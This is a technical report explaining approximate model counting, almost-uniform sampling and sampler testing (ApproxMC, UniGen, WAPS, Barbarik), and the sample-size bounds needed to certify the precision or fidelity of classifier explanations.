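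Chebyshev's inequality then limits the error. The probability that a quantity lies at least d from its mean is at most its variance divided by d². In the example with μ = 64, the estimate misses by more than a factor of 1.8 only if the cell holds fewer than 36 or more than 115 solutions. Any such count is at least 28.4 from the mean, so the probability of such a miss is at most 64/28.4², about 8%.

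The full proof has to account for m also depending on chance. Tan and colleagues cover the possible failures with four events, such as stopping far too early or finding a badly sized cell at the expected stage. The bounds on their probabilities are 1/62.5, 1/20.68, 1/10.84 and 1/4.92, which add up to 0.36.

A single round can fail 36% of the time, so ApproxMC runs several and takes the median. The median of nine rounds can be outside the tolerance only if at least five of the rounds are. If each round fails independently with probability 0.36, this happens with probability 0.189. With seven rounds the probability would be 0.217, so nine, the number ApproxMC uses, is the smallest odd number that achieves δ = 0.2. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) also describes current approximate counters as using a variance bound from pairwise independence followed by a median.

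### The solver behind the counter

Parity constraints are awkward for ordinary SAT solvers. Without new variables, an XOR of k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses to write. Some systems of parity equations also have only exponentially long proofs in the logic that the standard solving method uses. Beame and Sun (2026), in *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations*, explain that the solver CryptoMiniSat avoids this by combining ordinary search with Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations. ApproxMC runs on CryptoMiniSat. According to Soos and Meel (2019), in *BIRD*, connecting clauses and parity constraints more tightly made version 3 of ApproxMC 284 times faster than version 2 on average, over the formulas that both could count and that took more than a second.

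Telling ApproxMC which variables are inputs helps because it allows shorter XOR constraints, which are easier to solve. Narodytska and colleagues' formula for loan data has 21,000 variables, so a random XOR over all of them would contain about 10,500. If a hundred variables describe the input, an XOR over those would contain about 50. Meel's thesis presents an algorithm that searches for a small set of variables that determines all the others, and reports that this shortens XORs by up to two orders of magnitude.

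### Exact or approximate?

Ten years ago, approximate counters had a clear advantage on large formulas. Within 20 hours, the exact counter Cachet could handle formulas with up to 13,000 variables, while Meel and colleagues' ApproxMC handled some with over 400,000.

Exact counters now often outperform approximate ones, according to Marquis and colleagues, though approximation still works well for projected counts and for rough estimates on large formulas. The exact counter Ganak already outperformed ApproxMC3 in Sharma and colleagues' tests. Its successor, Ganak2, counted 1,121 of 1,600 past competition formulas within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier tool, as Soos and Meel (2025) report in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*.

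Whether exact or approximate counting works better depends heavily on the formulas. *CSB* (2026) presents a tool for formulas over bit-vectors, the fixed-length binary numbers that computers use. It counted the solutions of 640 of 661 formulas in approximate mode and 418 in exact mode. Naik and colleagues tested formulas that describe ensembles of decision trees, which are closer to the subject of this report. They count the regions of the input space in which changing a protected feature, such as age, can change the ensemble's output by more than a set margin. On 3,194 problems, their tool XCount, which is designed for these ensembles, outperformed the leading general counters, both exact and approximate, by an order of magnitude. XCount splits the problem into overlapping parts, represents them with decision diagrams, and estimates the size of their union with a proven error bound.

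The Model Counting Competition (2025) was the sixth in a series that began in 2020. According to a talk at the meeting Marquis and colleagues organised, one novelty was counters that detect when a group of clauses is a renamed copy of one they have already counted. The series covers plain, projected and weighted counting. In weighted counting, solutions can contribute different amounts to the total, so a forest's wide intervals could count for more than its narrow ones.

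*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends the method of small cells and medians to formulas that contain arithmetic, using a tool named pact. This might eventually help with boosted trees and ordinary neural networks, whose real-valued scores are hard to encode in CNF.

The 2019 conclusion that exact counting is infeasible for binarized networks is worth retesting. The formulas for these networks give correct counts without projection, and Ganak2 is much stronger than any tool available then.

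### The error of a ratio

Precision is a ratio of two counts, and each count has its own error. Narodytska and colleagues ran ApproxMC3 at its default settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, for both the numerator and the denominator. They do not derive the resulting guarantee for the ratio. The derivation below requires only the definition of ApproxMC3's guarantee.

Let a be the true numerator and b the true denominator. If both estimates are within tolerance, the largest possible estimate of the ratio is

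(1 + ε)a / (b/(1 + ε)) = (1 + ε)² · a/b

and the smallest is a/b divided by (1 + ε)². At ε = 0.8 the factor is 1.8² = 3.24. Each count can fail with probability 0.2, so the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 0.4. An estimated precision of 0.90 would be compatible with any true precision from 0.28 to 1, and even this range has no better than a 60% guarantee.

Narodytska and colleagues relied instead on errors measured in practice. They cite an error of 0.037 from earlier tests of ApproxMC3, and they saw similar errors in preliminary experiments with ratios. If both counts are off by at most 3.7%, the ratio is off by at most about 7.5%, which is small compared with the average gap of 0.34 that they found on census data between Anchor's reported precision and their own estimate.

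One would also expect an error of roughly a few percent. A cell with a mean of 64 has a standard deviation of at most 8, or 12.5%, and if cell sizes are roughly normally distributed, the median of nine such cells has a standard deviation of about 5%. An error of 0.037 is therefore believable, but it isn't proven for any particular formula. Errors can be measured only on formulas that some exact method can count, and Narodytska and colleagues thought exact methods couldn't count theirs. A certificate that uses their settings therefore has to include the factor of 3.24.

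There are several ways to get a better guarantee. One is to lower ε. At ε = 0.05, the factor for the ratio is 1.05², or about 1.10, but the cells are much larger. Another is to count the denominator exactly. An exact counter has a good chance of finishing because the denominator's formula can leave out the classifier. With an exact denominator, the factor is 1.8 and the failure probability is 0.2.

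When a rule has high precision, counting its exceptions bounds the precision much more tightly than counting its successes, because the same relative error is a smaller absolute error when the number is small. This remedy is not from the 2019 study either, but it follows from the same bound. Suppose the count of inputs that match the rule but get a different class, divided by the number that match, is 0.01. The true failure rate is then between 0.01/3.24 ≈ 0.003 and 0.01 × 3.24 ≈ 0.032, so the precision is between about 0.968 and 0.997. Counting the successes at the same settings would give an estimate near 0.99 and a guaranteed range from 0.31 to 1.

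By the same calculation, at the default tolerance a rule meets a 95% threshold if its estimated failure rate is below 0.05/3.24, about 0.015, and misses it if the estimate is above 0.05 × 3.24, about 0.16. Estimates in between need a smaller ε.

The failure probability is still 0.4, but running about 50 rounds per count instead of nine would reduce each δ to 0.025 and the total to 0.05. If the rule has fewer than 73 exceptions, ApproxMC doesn't draw any XOR constraints. It lists every exception and returns the exact number, and the user can see from the list which inputs the rule gets wrong.

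### Checking the counter

All of this assumes that ApproxMC behaves as it has been proved to. It is a heavily optimised program built on another heavily optimised program. Its answers are also random, so getting a different number on a second run doesn't reveal a bug. Marquis and colleagues write that bugs are still quite common in today's counters.

Tan and colleagues tackled the problem in two parts. They first proved the guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof by computer. That shows the algorithm is right, but it says nothing about whether the program follows the algorithm. So they also modified ApproxMC to write a record of each run, which a separate, formally verified program can check. (They call this record a certificate too.)

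For each round, the record gives the number m of XOR constraints and two lists of solutions. The first list has at least 73 solutions that satisfy the first m − 1 constraints, and the second has all the solutions that satisfy the first m. It is easy to check that each listed assignment is a solution, but hard to check that the second list is complete. The solver must therefore prove that no solution remains once extra clauses exclude the ones on the list, and another verified program checks its proof. At δ = 0.2 this takes nine proofs, however many variables the formula has. ApproxMC makes many more calls to the solver, but the checker can ignore them because they only served to find m.

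If the random bits come from a trustworthy source, the checker accepts a count outside the tolerance with probability at most δ, even if ApproxMC has many bugs.

Tan and colleagues tested the system on 1,896 formulas, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory. The ordinary ApproxMC produced counts for 1,211, and the version that writes records produced counts for 1,202. The checker fully confirmed 1,018 of the 1,202, or 84.7%. It ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on 46, and it found no errors in the records from the final version. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting. With each of three older methods of checking the solver's proofs, the checker confirmed between 527 and 623.

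The work also uncovered faults. CryptoMiniSat had a bug in its handling of XOR constraints that its usual random testing could not find. ApproxMC drew slightly biased random bits and could enter an infinite loop on certain random seeds. The published proof also had a gap, because one of its bounds holds only if ε is at most 1. The developers have fixed all of these previously unknown faults. The faults are a good reason not to take an unchecked count as proven, though they don't show that earlier counts were badly wrong.

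Counting is currently slower when the result must be checked. Tan and colleagues note that their checker does not cover two techniques, an automatic search for a small set of determining variables and a newer rounding method, which together raise the number of formulas counted from 1,211 to 1,787. Exact counters produce different checkable records, either a trace of the search or a proof that the compiled circuit is equivalent to the original formula.

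These checks also cannot show whether the formula represents the classifier correctly, because they only compare the count with the formula. The faulty encoding of the loan classifier that turned a precision of 75% into 90% would pass all of them.

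## How are random inputs drawn from a constrained space?

One can also estimate precision or fidelity by drawing allowed inputs at random, running the classifier on each, and recording how often the explanation agrees with it. The classifier can remain a black box, so the formula has to describe only the input constraint φ and the rule. The difficulty is drawing every allowed input with equal probability.

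### Rejection and repair

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. It sets every feature by a fair coin flip, keeps the result if it satisfies φ, and otherwise starts again. Every input that satisfies φ is equally likely to be the one it keeps. In the loan example in which students cannot own homes, 12 of the 16 combinations satisfy φ, so each sample takes about 1.3 draws (16/12) on average.

The number of draws needed per sample rises quickly as φ gets stricter. A condition of the form "a exactly when b", like the one on past contact in the bank data, rules out half of all combinations. Thirty such conditions on separate pairs of features leave one combination in 2³⁰, so a single sample takes about a billion draws. In this case, one can instead set a by a coin flip and copy its value into b, but there is no general shortcut like this when conditions overlap.

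Repairing bad draws instead of discarding them can bias the sample. Suppose a program sets the four loan features by coin flips and removes the home whenever it draws a student who owns one. Each of the four inputs with a student and no home can arise either directly or through a repair, so its probability is 2/16, while each of the other eight allowed inputs has probability 1/16. As the program draws more samples, the measured precision of the rule "employed implies approve" approaches 5/8, or 62.5%, although the correct figure is 4/6, about 67%. If the program removes the student status instead, the measured precision approaches 75%. Starting from perturbed copies of one input doesn't remove the bias, because some allowed inputs still result from more repairs than others.

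### Perfectly uniform and almost uniform

A perfectly uniform sampler returns each of N allowed inputs with probability 1/N. An almost-uniform sampler returns each of them with a probability between

1/((1 + η)N) and (1 + η)/N

where η is the sampler tolerance. With 12 allowed inputs and η = 0.1, every input has a probability between 7.6% and 9.2%. Either kind of sampler may sometimes return nothing, provided that the probability of this stays below some constant less than 1. The user then just runs it again.

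The repaired loan sampler returns some inputs with probability 12.5% and the others with probability 6.25%, whereas a uniform sampler would return each with probability 8.3%. It therefore counts as almost uniform with tolerance η = 0.5. In larger spaces, thousands of invalid draws may be repaired to the same input, so no fixed tolerance covers every case.

### Why sampling is about as hard as counting

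Another method sets one feature at a time and flips a coin only when φ leaves a choice, but it does not sample the allowed inputs uniformly. If the program sets student status first, half of its applicants will be students, all of whom it must mark as not owning a home. Only 4 of the 12 allowed inputs are students, so it should choose "student" with probability 1/3.

That probability is a ratio of two counts: the allowed inputs with a student, divided by all allowed inputs. If a program computes this ratio exactly for each feature in turn, given the values already set, its samples are perfectly uniform. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that approximate counts are enough for almost-uniform samples. The counts have to be very accurate, because their errors multiply. With a hundred features, an error factor of 1.8 at every step could compound to about 10²⁵. *On Almost-Uniform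 Generation of SAT Solutions* (Delannoy and Meel, 2022) states that the method calls the counter about 2n times for n variables, each time with a tolerance of 1/n and a tiny failure probability.

Uniform samples can also be used to count the allowed inputs. Suppose the samples show that 2/3 of allowed applicants are not students, half of those own homes, half of those have jobs, and half of those have defaulted. The one input with all four properties then makes up 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 of the total, so there are 12 allowed inputs. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed that for many problems approximate counting and almost-uniform sampling reduce to each other in this way, and Meel and colleagues conclude that the two have similar complexity. So sampling doesn't avoid the hardness of counting, but it has an advantage for certificates because the hard part involves only φ and the rule,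 while counting also involves a formula for the classifier.

The 1986 method is too slow to use directly. Delannoy and Meel ran it on 562 formulas with a one-hour limit, and it timed out on 544 of them.

### UniGen, step by step

UniGen, which Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi developed, calls a counter only once. It then splits the solutions into cells with random XOR constraints, as the counter ApproxMC does, and picks a solution from one cell. Meel gives the procedure:

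1. Compute a target cell size and an acceptable range from η. At η = 6, the setting in Meel's experiments, the target is 40 solutions and the range is 26 to 62.
2. If the formula has no more solutions than the top of the range, list them all and return one at random.
3. Otherwise, run ApproxMC once, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, to estimate the number of solutions.
4. Use the estimate to find four consecutive candidates for the number of XOR constraints.
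5. Add random XOR constraints up to the smallest candidate and list the solutions that remain. If their number is out of range, add another constraint and list again, up to the largest candidate.
6. If a cell is in range, return one of its solutions at random. If none is, return nothing.

For the formula with 2²⁰ solutions, which ApproxMC estimated at 999,424, UniGen's candidates are 13, 14, 15 and 16 constraints. Thirteen constraints leave too many solutions, so UniGen usually stops at 14 or 15. Drawing further samples from the same formula repeats only the last two steps.

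The proof that the result is almost uniform bounds the probability of drawing any given solution y. With m constraints, y lands in the chosen cell with probability exactly 2⁻ᵐ. If the cell has an acceptable size, UniGen then picks y from it with probability between 1/62 and 1/26. The proof must bound the cell's size given that y is in it, which requires a slightly stronger property than counting did, namely that any two other solutions still behave independently once y's place is known. Random XOR constraints have this property because any three solutions satisfy them independently.

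The proof works only for η above 1.71, and it guarantees a sample in at least 62% of runs. In practice, UniGen succeeded in at least 98% of runs on the formulas in Meel's main comparison. Meel also drew four million samples from a formula with 16,384 solutions, an average of 244 per solution, and the spread of counts was almost identical to that of a perfectly uniform sampler. At η = 6, the guarantee would have allowed expected counts from 35 to about 1,700.

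UniGen's guarantee also leaves room for substantial error. The repaired loan sampler, with η = 0.5, is well within the bounds proved for UniGen, but its precision figure was still off by four percentage points. UniGen performs well in tests, but a certificate that relies only on proved results cannot count that performance as evidence.

Delannoy and Meel's sampler, UniSamp, works for any η above zero. It mainly improves on UniGen in the last step, where UniGen favours solutions in small cells because each has a better chance of being picked. At η = 0.3, UniSamp instead draws a random number k from 1 to 802 and returns the k-th solution in the cell, if there is one. Every solution in the cell then has a 1/802 probability of being returned, whether the cell holds 100 solutions or 700. If the cell holds more than 802, which is rare, UniSamp returns nothing. Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and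 Erez Petrank had used the same method in 2000 in a perfectly uniform sampler, which timed out on all 562 of Delannoy and Meel's formulas.

UniSamp handled all 562 formulas at η = 0.3, but many runs return no sample. The proven success rate is only 5%, though most of the formulas that Delannoy and Meel list gave a sample in roughly 20% to 30% of runs. One formula with 188,361 variables took 315 seconds per sample, so a thousand samples would take about 88 hours on one processor core.

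### Which variables need to be random?

An independent support is a set of variables whose values determine all the others. If a formula requires a and b to be equal, then {a}, {b} and {a, b} are all independent supports. Like ApproxMC, UniGen keeps its XOR constraints short by choosing their variables only from an independent support. One formula in Meel's tests has 63,797 variables and a support of 25. On that formula, UniGen's constraints contained 13 variables on average, and a sample took 34 seconds. An earlier sampler, UniWit, chose from all the variables, so its constraints averaged 31,888 variables, and a sample took 3,461 seconds. The largest formula that UniGen handled had 486,193 variables but a support of 31.

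When φ needs extra variables, the input features are an independent support as long as they determine the extra variables. If they don't, the sampler has to treat solutions that differ only in the extra variables as the same input. Otherwise, an input with seven solutions will be drawn seven times as often as an input with one.

### Several samples from one cell

UniGen lists dozens of solutions from a cell and discards all but one. Its successor, UniGen2, keeps a batch from each cell, which cut the computation per sample about tenfold in Meel's experiments. UniGen2 needs a looser tolerance η, of at least 6.84. At η = 16, Meel's formulas give batches of 11 solutions from cells of 11 to 63. The batches don't depend on each other, so many processors can produce them at once without communicating.

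The samples within a batch are not independent, because they are always distinct and all satisfy the same parity constraints. The bitwise XOR of any three solutions in a cell also satisfies those constraints, so if it is a solution of the formula, it must be in the same cell.

Dependence between samples from the same cell matters little for UniGen2's original purpose, generating test inputs that expose bugs in hardware designs, because one good input is enough to reveal a bug. It matters more for a certificate, because the usual sample-size formulas assume independent samples. The safe choices are to keep one sample per cell or to treat each batch as a single observation.

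Lai, Meel and Yap (2022), in *CCDD*, list UniGen3 as a further improvement of the same sampler.

### Unequal weights

Sometimes the allowed inputs should not all be equally likely. For example, when a random forest splits a numeric feature into intervals, wide intervals should be drawn more often than narrow ones. Meel and colleagues extended their hashing method to such cases and sampled from formulas with over 60,000 variables. The method works well only if the tilt, the ratio of the largest solution weight to the smallest, is small.

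Another approach turns weights into extra solutions. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, use "chain formulas", short formulas with a chosen number of solutions. For example, a₁ ∨ (a₂ ∧ (a₃ ∨ a₄)) is true for 11 of the 16 settings of its variables. If added clauses make this formula true exactly when a feature is true, each input with the feature has 11 solutions and each input without it has 5. An ordinary uniform sampler is then 11/5 times as likely to return a given input with the feature as a given input without it. The duplicate solutions are deliberate here, though they would distort a plain count of inputs.

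### Sampling from a compiled circuit

If φ can be compiled into a decision diagram or a d-DNNF circuit, perfectly uniform sampling is easy and needs no hashing. After the usual counting pass, the sampler walks down from the top. At a choice between alternatives, it picks one with probability proportional to its solution count. Where the circuit joins separate parts, the sampler samples each part and combines the results.

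To draw a random approved applicant from the loan classifier's four-node diagram, the sampler starts at the test for a job. The classifier approves three quarters of applicants with jobs and one quarter of those without, so the sampler chooses "job" with probability (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/4) = 3/4. Among applicants with jobs, the classifier approves all home owners and half of the rest, so the sampler then chooses "home" with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Earlier default and student status no longer affect the outcome, so the sampler sets each with a fair coin flip. Any given applicant with a job and a home is therefore drawn with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is correct because the classifier approves eight inputs and each should be equally likely.

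WAPS, short for "weighted and projected sampling", is a sampler based on compilation. It draws independent samples from the exact target distribution, and Meel and colleagues use it as their standard of an ideal sampler. However, compilation can run out of time or memory. Lai and colleagues made it succeed more often by using a type of circuit that directly records when two literals always have equal values. The bank's condition about past contact is an equivalence of this kind. Their sampler handled 780 test formulas, compared with 648 for the best earlier one.

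Compilation looks especially promising for certificates because the circuit has to represent only φ. A few dozen conditions on a table of client data make a far smaller formula than a neural network does. If the circuit fits in memory, η is zero and each further sample takes little computation.

### Fast samplers without guarantees

Other samplers are faster but lack proofs about the distribution of their output. QuickSampler makes new solutions by altering ones it has already found. CMSGen is the solver CryptoMiniSat with many of its choices randomised. Its developers repeatedly adjusted settings, such as how often the solver abandons its search and restarts, until the output passed a test of uniformity. Soos, Golia and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* that the search procedure inside a modern solver is too hard to analyse for anyone to prove what distribution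 it produces. Whether CMSGen is good enough for a certificate therefore depends on how much we can learn from the test.

### How does anyone know that a sampler is uniform?

Checking that a sampler is uniform from its output alone can take too many samples to be practical. *Towards Practical Distribution Testing* (Pote, 2025) cites a proof that any test that uses only samples needs on the order of 2^(n/2) of them to tell a uniform distribution over n bits from one that is far from uniform, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. Intuitively, a sampler that never returns half of the solutions still produces different, valid solutions, and nothing looks wrong until they start to repeat.

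Barbarik, which Sourav Chakraborty and Meel published in 2019, avoids this barrier by changing the formula it gives to the sampler. It works in rounds:

1. Draw one solution, σ₁, from the sampler under test and another, σ₂, from a trusted uniform sampler.
2. Build a new formula that allows only σ₁ and σ₂ on the original variables. Extra variables give each of them the same large number of versions, so that the formula doesn't look trivial.
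3. Run the sampler under test on the new formula many times and record how often σ₁ comes up.
4. Reject the sampler if σ₁ comes up much more than half the time. Otherwise go on to another pair.

Using two sources helps reveal an uneven sampler. A solution that the tested sampler returns too often is likely to appear as σ₁, while the trusted sampler is likely to supply one that the tested sampler returns too rarely. Conditioning on these two solutions then makes a tiny difference in their probabilities detectable. Two solutions with probabilities of 2 × 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ would practically never recur in ordinary sampling, but when sampling is restricted to that pair, the first appears twice as often as the second.

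The repaired loan sampler returns each student without a home twice as often as anyone else. A round reveals this bias if σ₁ is such a student, which has probability 1/2, and σ₂ is not, which has probability 2/3. Meel and colleagues use 14 rounds in Barbarik2, a version that also handles weights. With equal weights, their settings require about 6,200 samples per round and reject the sampler if σ₁'s share exceeds 58%. The repaired sampler would give σ₁ a share of about 67% in a third of all rounds. The chance that none of the 14 rounds reveals the bias this way is therefore only 0.3%.

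This calculation assumes that the sampler treats σ₁ and σ₂ in the new formula as it did in the original. Meel and colleagues call this assumption "subquery consistency", and nobody knows how to check it. It matters only when the test accepts a sampler. A sampler close to uniform on every formula will pass with high probability whether or not the assumption holds, so rejection is good evidence of a fault. Acceptance is weaker evidence of uniformity, because an uneven sampler might happen to sample the two-solution formulas evenly.

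The settings also leave a wide gap between the samplers Barbarik2 must accept and those it must reject. It is guaranteed to accept a sampler whose probabilities are all within 10% of the target, but it is guaranteed to reject one only if its total variation distance from the target is at least 0.8. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of inputs.) A sampler that never returned four fifths of the solutions and was uniform on the rest would be exactly at that limit. The loan example suggests that the test catches much milder faults in practice, but this isn't guaranteed.

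### What the tests found

Meel and colleagues ran Barbarik2 on weighted versions of three samplers, using 72 formulas:

| Sampler | Proven guarantee | Formulas it could sample | Accepted | Rejected | Test timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen | yes | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| STS | no | 72 | 7 | 62 | 3 |
| QuickSampler | no | 72 | 4 | 68 | 0 |

So the two samplers that could handle every formula usually produced distributions far from the intended one. An earlier comparison, using ordinary statistics without guarantees, had found two samplers indistinguishable, although it came with a warning about the statistics. The rejections also give some support to subquery consistency, since a sampler that behaved differently on the new formulas might not have been rejected.

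Meel and colleagues argue that the test is useful even though it requires a trusted sampler, because that sampler, WAPS, is slow. The test needs only 14 samples from WAPS, and if the fast sampler passes, it can draw the rest.

CMSGen's developers tuned it with Barbarik's help, and it passed Barbarik on every formula. Soos and colleagues suspected that its sampling was still uneven and designed a harder test, ScalBarbarik. The test's formulas have two groups of solutions, one easy for a solver to find and one hard, with the difficulty based on a cryptographic function. A solver that restarts often should keep returning to the easy group. CMSGen failed this test. When Soos and colleagues made it restart less often, it failed only on harder formulas, but it sampled more slowly. They conclude that CMSGen's output is better than QuickSampler's and worse than UniGen's. For a certificate, then,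 passing Barbarik is poor evidence about a sampler whose developers tuned it to pass that test.

### The cost of testing

For uniform sampling, the number of samples Barbarik needs doesn't depend on the number of variables. The number Barbarik2 needs for weighted sampling grows, in the worst case, with the square of the tilt, which reached 10¹¹ in Meel and colleagues' formulas. For one formula, the theoretical limit was 6 × 10²⁷ samples, but the test rejected STS after 14,012.

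*On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) reduced the worst-case number of samples needed to test a sampler from exponential in the number of variables to linear. Its tester, Barbarik3, sorts solutions into buckets whose target probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. It first checks that the sampler draws from each bucket about as often as it should, then compares pairs only within a bucket, where a few samples are enough to reveal a difference. Barbarik3 needed a tenth as many samples as Barbarik2 to test a weighted UniGen3, and 1/450 as many to test the weighted STS. The best known lower bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of variables, so a test that needs fewer samples may be possible.

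Some newer testers condition on more than two solutions at a time. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers Using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents Lachesis, a tester that restricts a sampler to an interval of whole numbers. It is up to 1,000 times faster than earlier testers and works even when the range of possible numbers is infinite. It is for samplers of standard distributions such as the Poisson and the binomial, so it could check how a program draws a numeric feature such as age, but not whether the program samples evenly from the solutions of φ.

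For formulas, a more suitable approach is to fix the values of some variables and let the sampler choose the rest, as happens when sampling the inputs that match a rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a 2025 tester by Meel, Gunjan Kumar and Pote that works this way. Pote's thesis uses the same kind of conditioning to estimate the total variation distance itself, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. A certificate can use this estimate directly, because a sampler at a distance of 0.02 from uniform shifts the expected value of a measured precision by at most two percentage points.

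## How many samples does a certificate need?

Shrotri and colleagues built their tool, CLIME, on sampling, so it needs a formula only for the input constraint φ and can simply query the classifier. CLIME samples solutions of φ and records a 1 for each solution that the classifier and the surrogate put in the same class, and a 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the estimated fidelity.

Precision works the same way once the user adds the rule to φ, so that the sampler draws only inputs that match the rule. If the user instead sampled from φ alone and discarded inputs that don't match, a rule that matches 1% of the allowed inputs would leave only about one usable draw in a hundred. The sampling estimate is a single average, whereas approximate counting divides one estimated count by another, so their errors can multiply.

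### How much can an uneven sampler distort the result?

Suppose there are N allowed inputs and the surrogate agrees with the classifier on K of them, so the true fidelity is ρ = K/N. A sampler with tolerance η returns each input with a probability within a factor of 1 + η of 1/N. (If it sometimes returns nothing, these bounds have to hold for the samples it does return.) Adding up the probabilities of the K inputs gives the chance ρ′ that a random sample shows agreement:

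ρ/(1 + η) ≤ ρ′ ≤ (1 + η)ρ

So the sampler can shift the measured rate by at most a factor of 1 + η. Extra samples don't reduce this error, because the average converges to ρ′ instead of ρ.

Adding up the probabilities of the other N − K inputs gives a similar bound on disagreement:

(1 − ρ)/(1 + η) ≤ 1 − ρ′ ≤ (1 + η)(1 − ρ)

This second bound, which CLIME doesn't use, is much tighter for good explanations. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.05, the first bound puts ρ′ between 0.857 and 0.945, and the second puts it between 0.895 and 0.905.

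Both bounds need a small η. At η = 6, which Meel used in experiments with the sampler UniGen, a surrogate that fails on 10% of inputs could appear to fail on anything from 1.4% to 70%. Shrotri and colleagues say a later version, UniGen3, is good enough for almost-uniform sampling. But their algorithm calls for tolerances of a few percent, and the proof for UniGen holds only for tolerances above 1.71. UniSamp or the perfectly uniform WAPS would be a safer choice.

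### Absolute and relative error

For now, assume that the sampler is perfectly uniform. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average ρ̂ of n independent results is likely to be from ρ:

Pr[ |ρ̂ − ρ| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right side equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2026) describes this as a simple stopping rule with guaranteed accuracy. At δ = 0.05, keeping the error within five percentage points takes 738 samples, and keeping it within one point takes 18,445.

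The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. Each sample contributes a single 0 or 1, so a classifier with ten thousand features needs no more samples than one with four, although drawing each sample may take much longer.

The error t is absolute, a fixed number of percentage points. An error of five points is fine for a fidelity of about 90%, but if a rule fails on 1% of inputs, the estimated failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. A relative error ε scales with the quantity being estimated, so with ε = 0.05, an estimate of a 1% rate has to be between 0.95% and 1.05%.

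Guaranteeing a relative error with Hoeffding's inequality takes many samples when the rate is low. In this example, t would have to be 0.0005, which takes 7.4 million samples. The inequality does not account for the variance, ρ(1 − ρ), which is only 0.0099 at ρ = 0.01, compared with 0.25 at ρ = 0.5. Choosing t = ερ also requires knowing ρ, the rate being estimated. Wu and Kawai note that extending the rule to relative error would require a lower bound on the unknown rate.

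### The AA algorithm

Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross published a way around both problems in 2000. Their AA algorithm estimates the mean μ of any random quantity between 0 and 1 to within a relative error ε, except with probability at most δ. Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, sets out its three stages:

1. Find a rough estimate of μ. For 0/1 results, this means drawing samples until the number of 1s reaches a preset total, then dividing the total by the number of draws. The relative tolerance at this stage is √ε or 1/2, whichever is smaller, and the failure probability is δ/3.
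2. Estimate the variance σ². Draw fresh samples in pairs and average half the squared difference within each pair. With 0/1 results, this is ½ when the two differ and 0 when they match. A pair differs with probability 2μ(1 − μ), so the average approaches μ(1 − μ), which is the variance. If the result is below ε times the rough mean, use that product instead.
3. Use the two estimates to calculate a final sample size, draw that many fresh samples, and return their average.

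The number of samples is proportional to

max(σ²/μ², ε/μ) · ln(2/δ)/ε²

For 0/1 results, σ²/μ² equals (1 − μ)/μ, and the ε/μ term matters only when μ is above 1 − ε. At ε = δ = 0.05, the expression is about 164 when μ is 0.9 and 146,000 when μ is 0.01. Dagum and colleagues proved that every method with the same guarantee needs at least a constant multiple of this many samples. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert therefore call AA's efficiency "optimal" up to a constant factor in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping* (2008).

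The constant is large, though. With Jones's constants, and assuming the first two stages produce accurate estimates, a rate of 0.9 takes about 375 draws in the first stage and 1,850 in each of the other two. The total of about 4,080 is 25 times the 164 from the formula. A rate of 0.01 takes about 1.85 million draws.

Few users need to know a 1% failure rate to within a twentieth of its value. Setting ε = 0.5 reduces the expression from 146,000 to about 1,460, and the estimate is still accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%.

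### Screening out bad explanations

AA takes longest when the rate is low, so the surrogates that nobody wants would be the most expensive to certify. Shrotri and colleagues point out that a user who rejects anything with a fidelity below 0.1 doesn't care whether the figure is 0.05 or 0.01. CLIME therefore starts with a cheaper test, checkThreshold, which takes the classifier, the surrogate, ε, δ and a threshold γ:

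1. Compute a margin ν = min( ε + ε²/2 − γε/2, (ε − γε/2)/(1 + ε/2) ).
2. Set the number of samples to N = ln(1/δ)/(2ν²), rounded up.
3. Draw N solutions of φ with sampler tolerance ε/2.
4. Compute C, the share of samples on which the surrogate and the classifier agree.
5. Return True, meaning "below the threshold", if C ≤ γ. Otherwise return False.

The test should reject a surrogate with ρ ≤ γ − ε and pass one with ρ ≥ γ + ε, each with probability at least 1 − δ. With a perfect sampler, the test makes a mistake only if C is off by at least ε. An uneven sampler reduces this margin to ν.

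For a bad surrogate, the most the sampler can do is raise the expected result to

(1 + ε/2)(γ − ε) = γ − (ε + ε²/2 − γε/2)

so the expected result is still below γ by at least the first expression in the definition of ν. For a good surrogate, the sampler can lower the expected result to

(γ + ε)/(1 + ε/2) = γ + (ε − γε/2)/(1 + ε/2)

which is above γ by the second expression. In both cases the test is wrong only if C misses its expected value by at least ν in one particular direction. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives this a probability of at most exp(−2Nν²), and setting that equal to δ gives the N in step 2. The second expression is always the smaller one, so the minimum could be left out.

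With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the two expressions are 0.065 and 0.057, and N is 459 for any number of features. A perfectly uniform sampler would need only 150 samples, because ν would be 0.1. Under the bound on disagreement, a sampler with tolerance 0.05 can raise a fidelity of 0.7 to at most 0.714, rather than the 0.735 used in CLIME. Applying this bound in both cases gives a margin of 0.086, so 204 samples would be enough.

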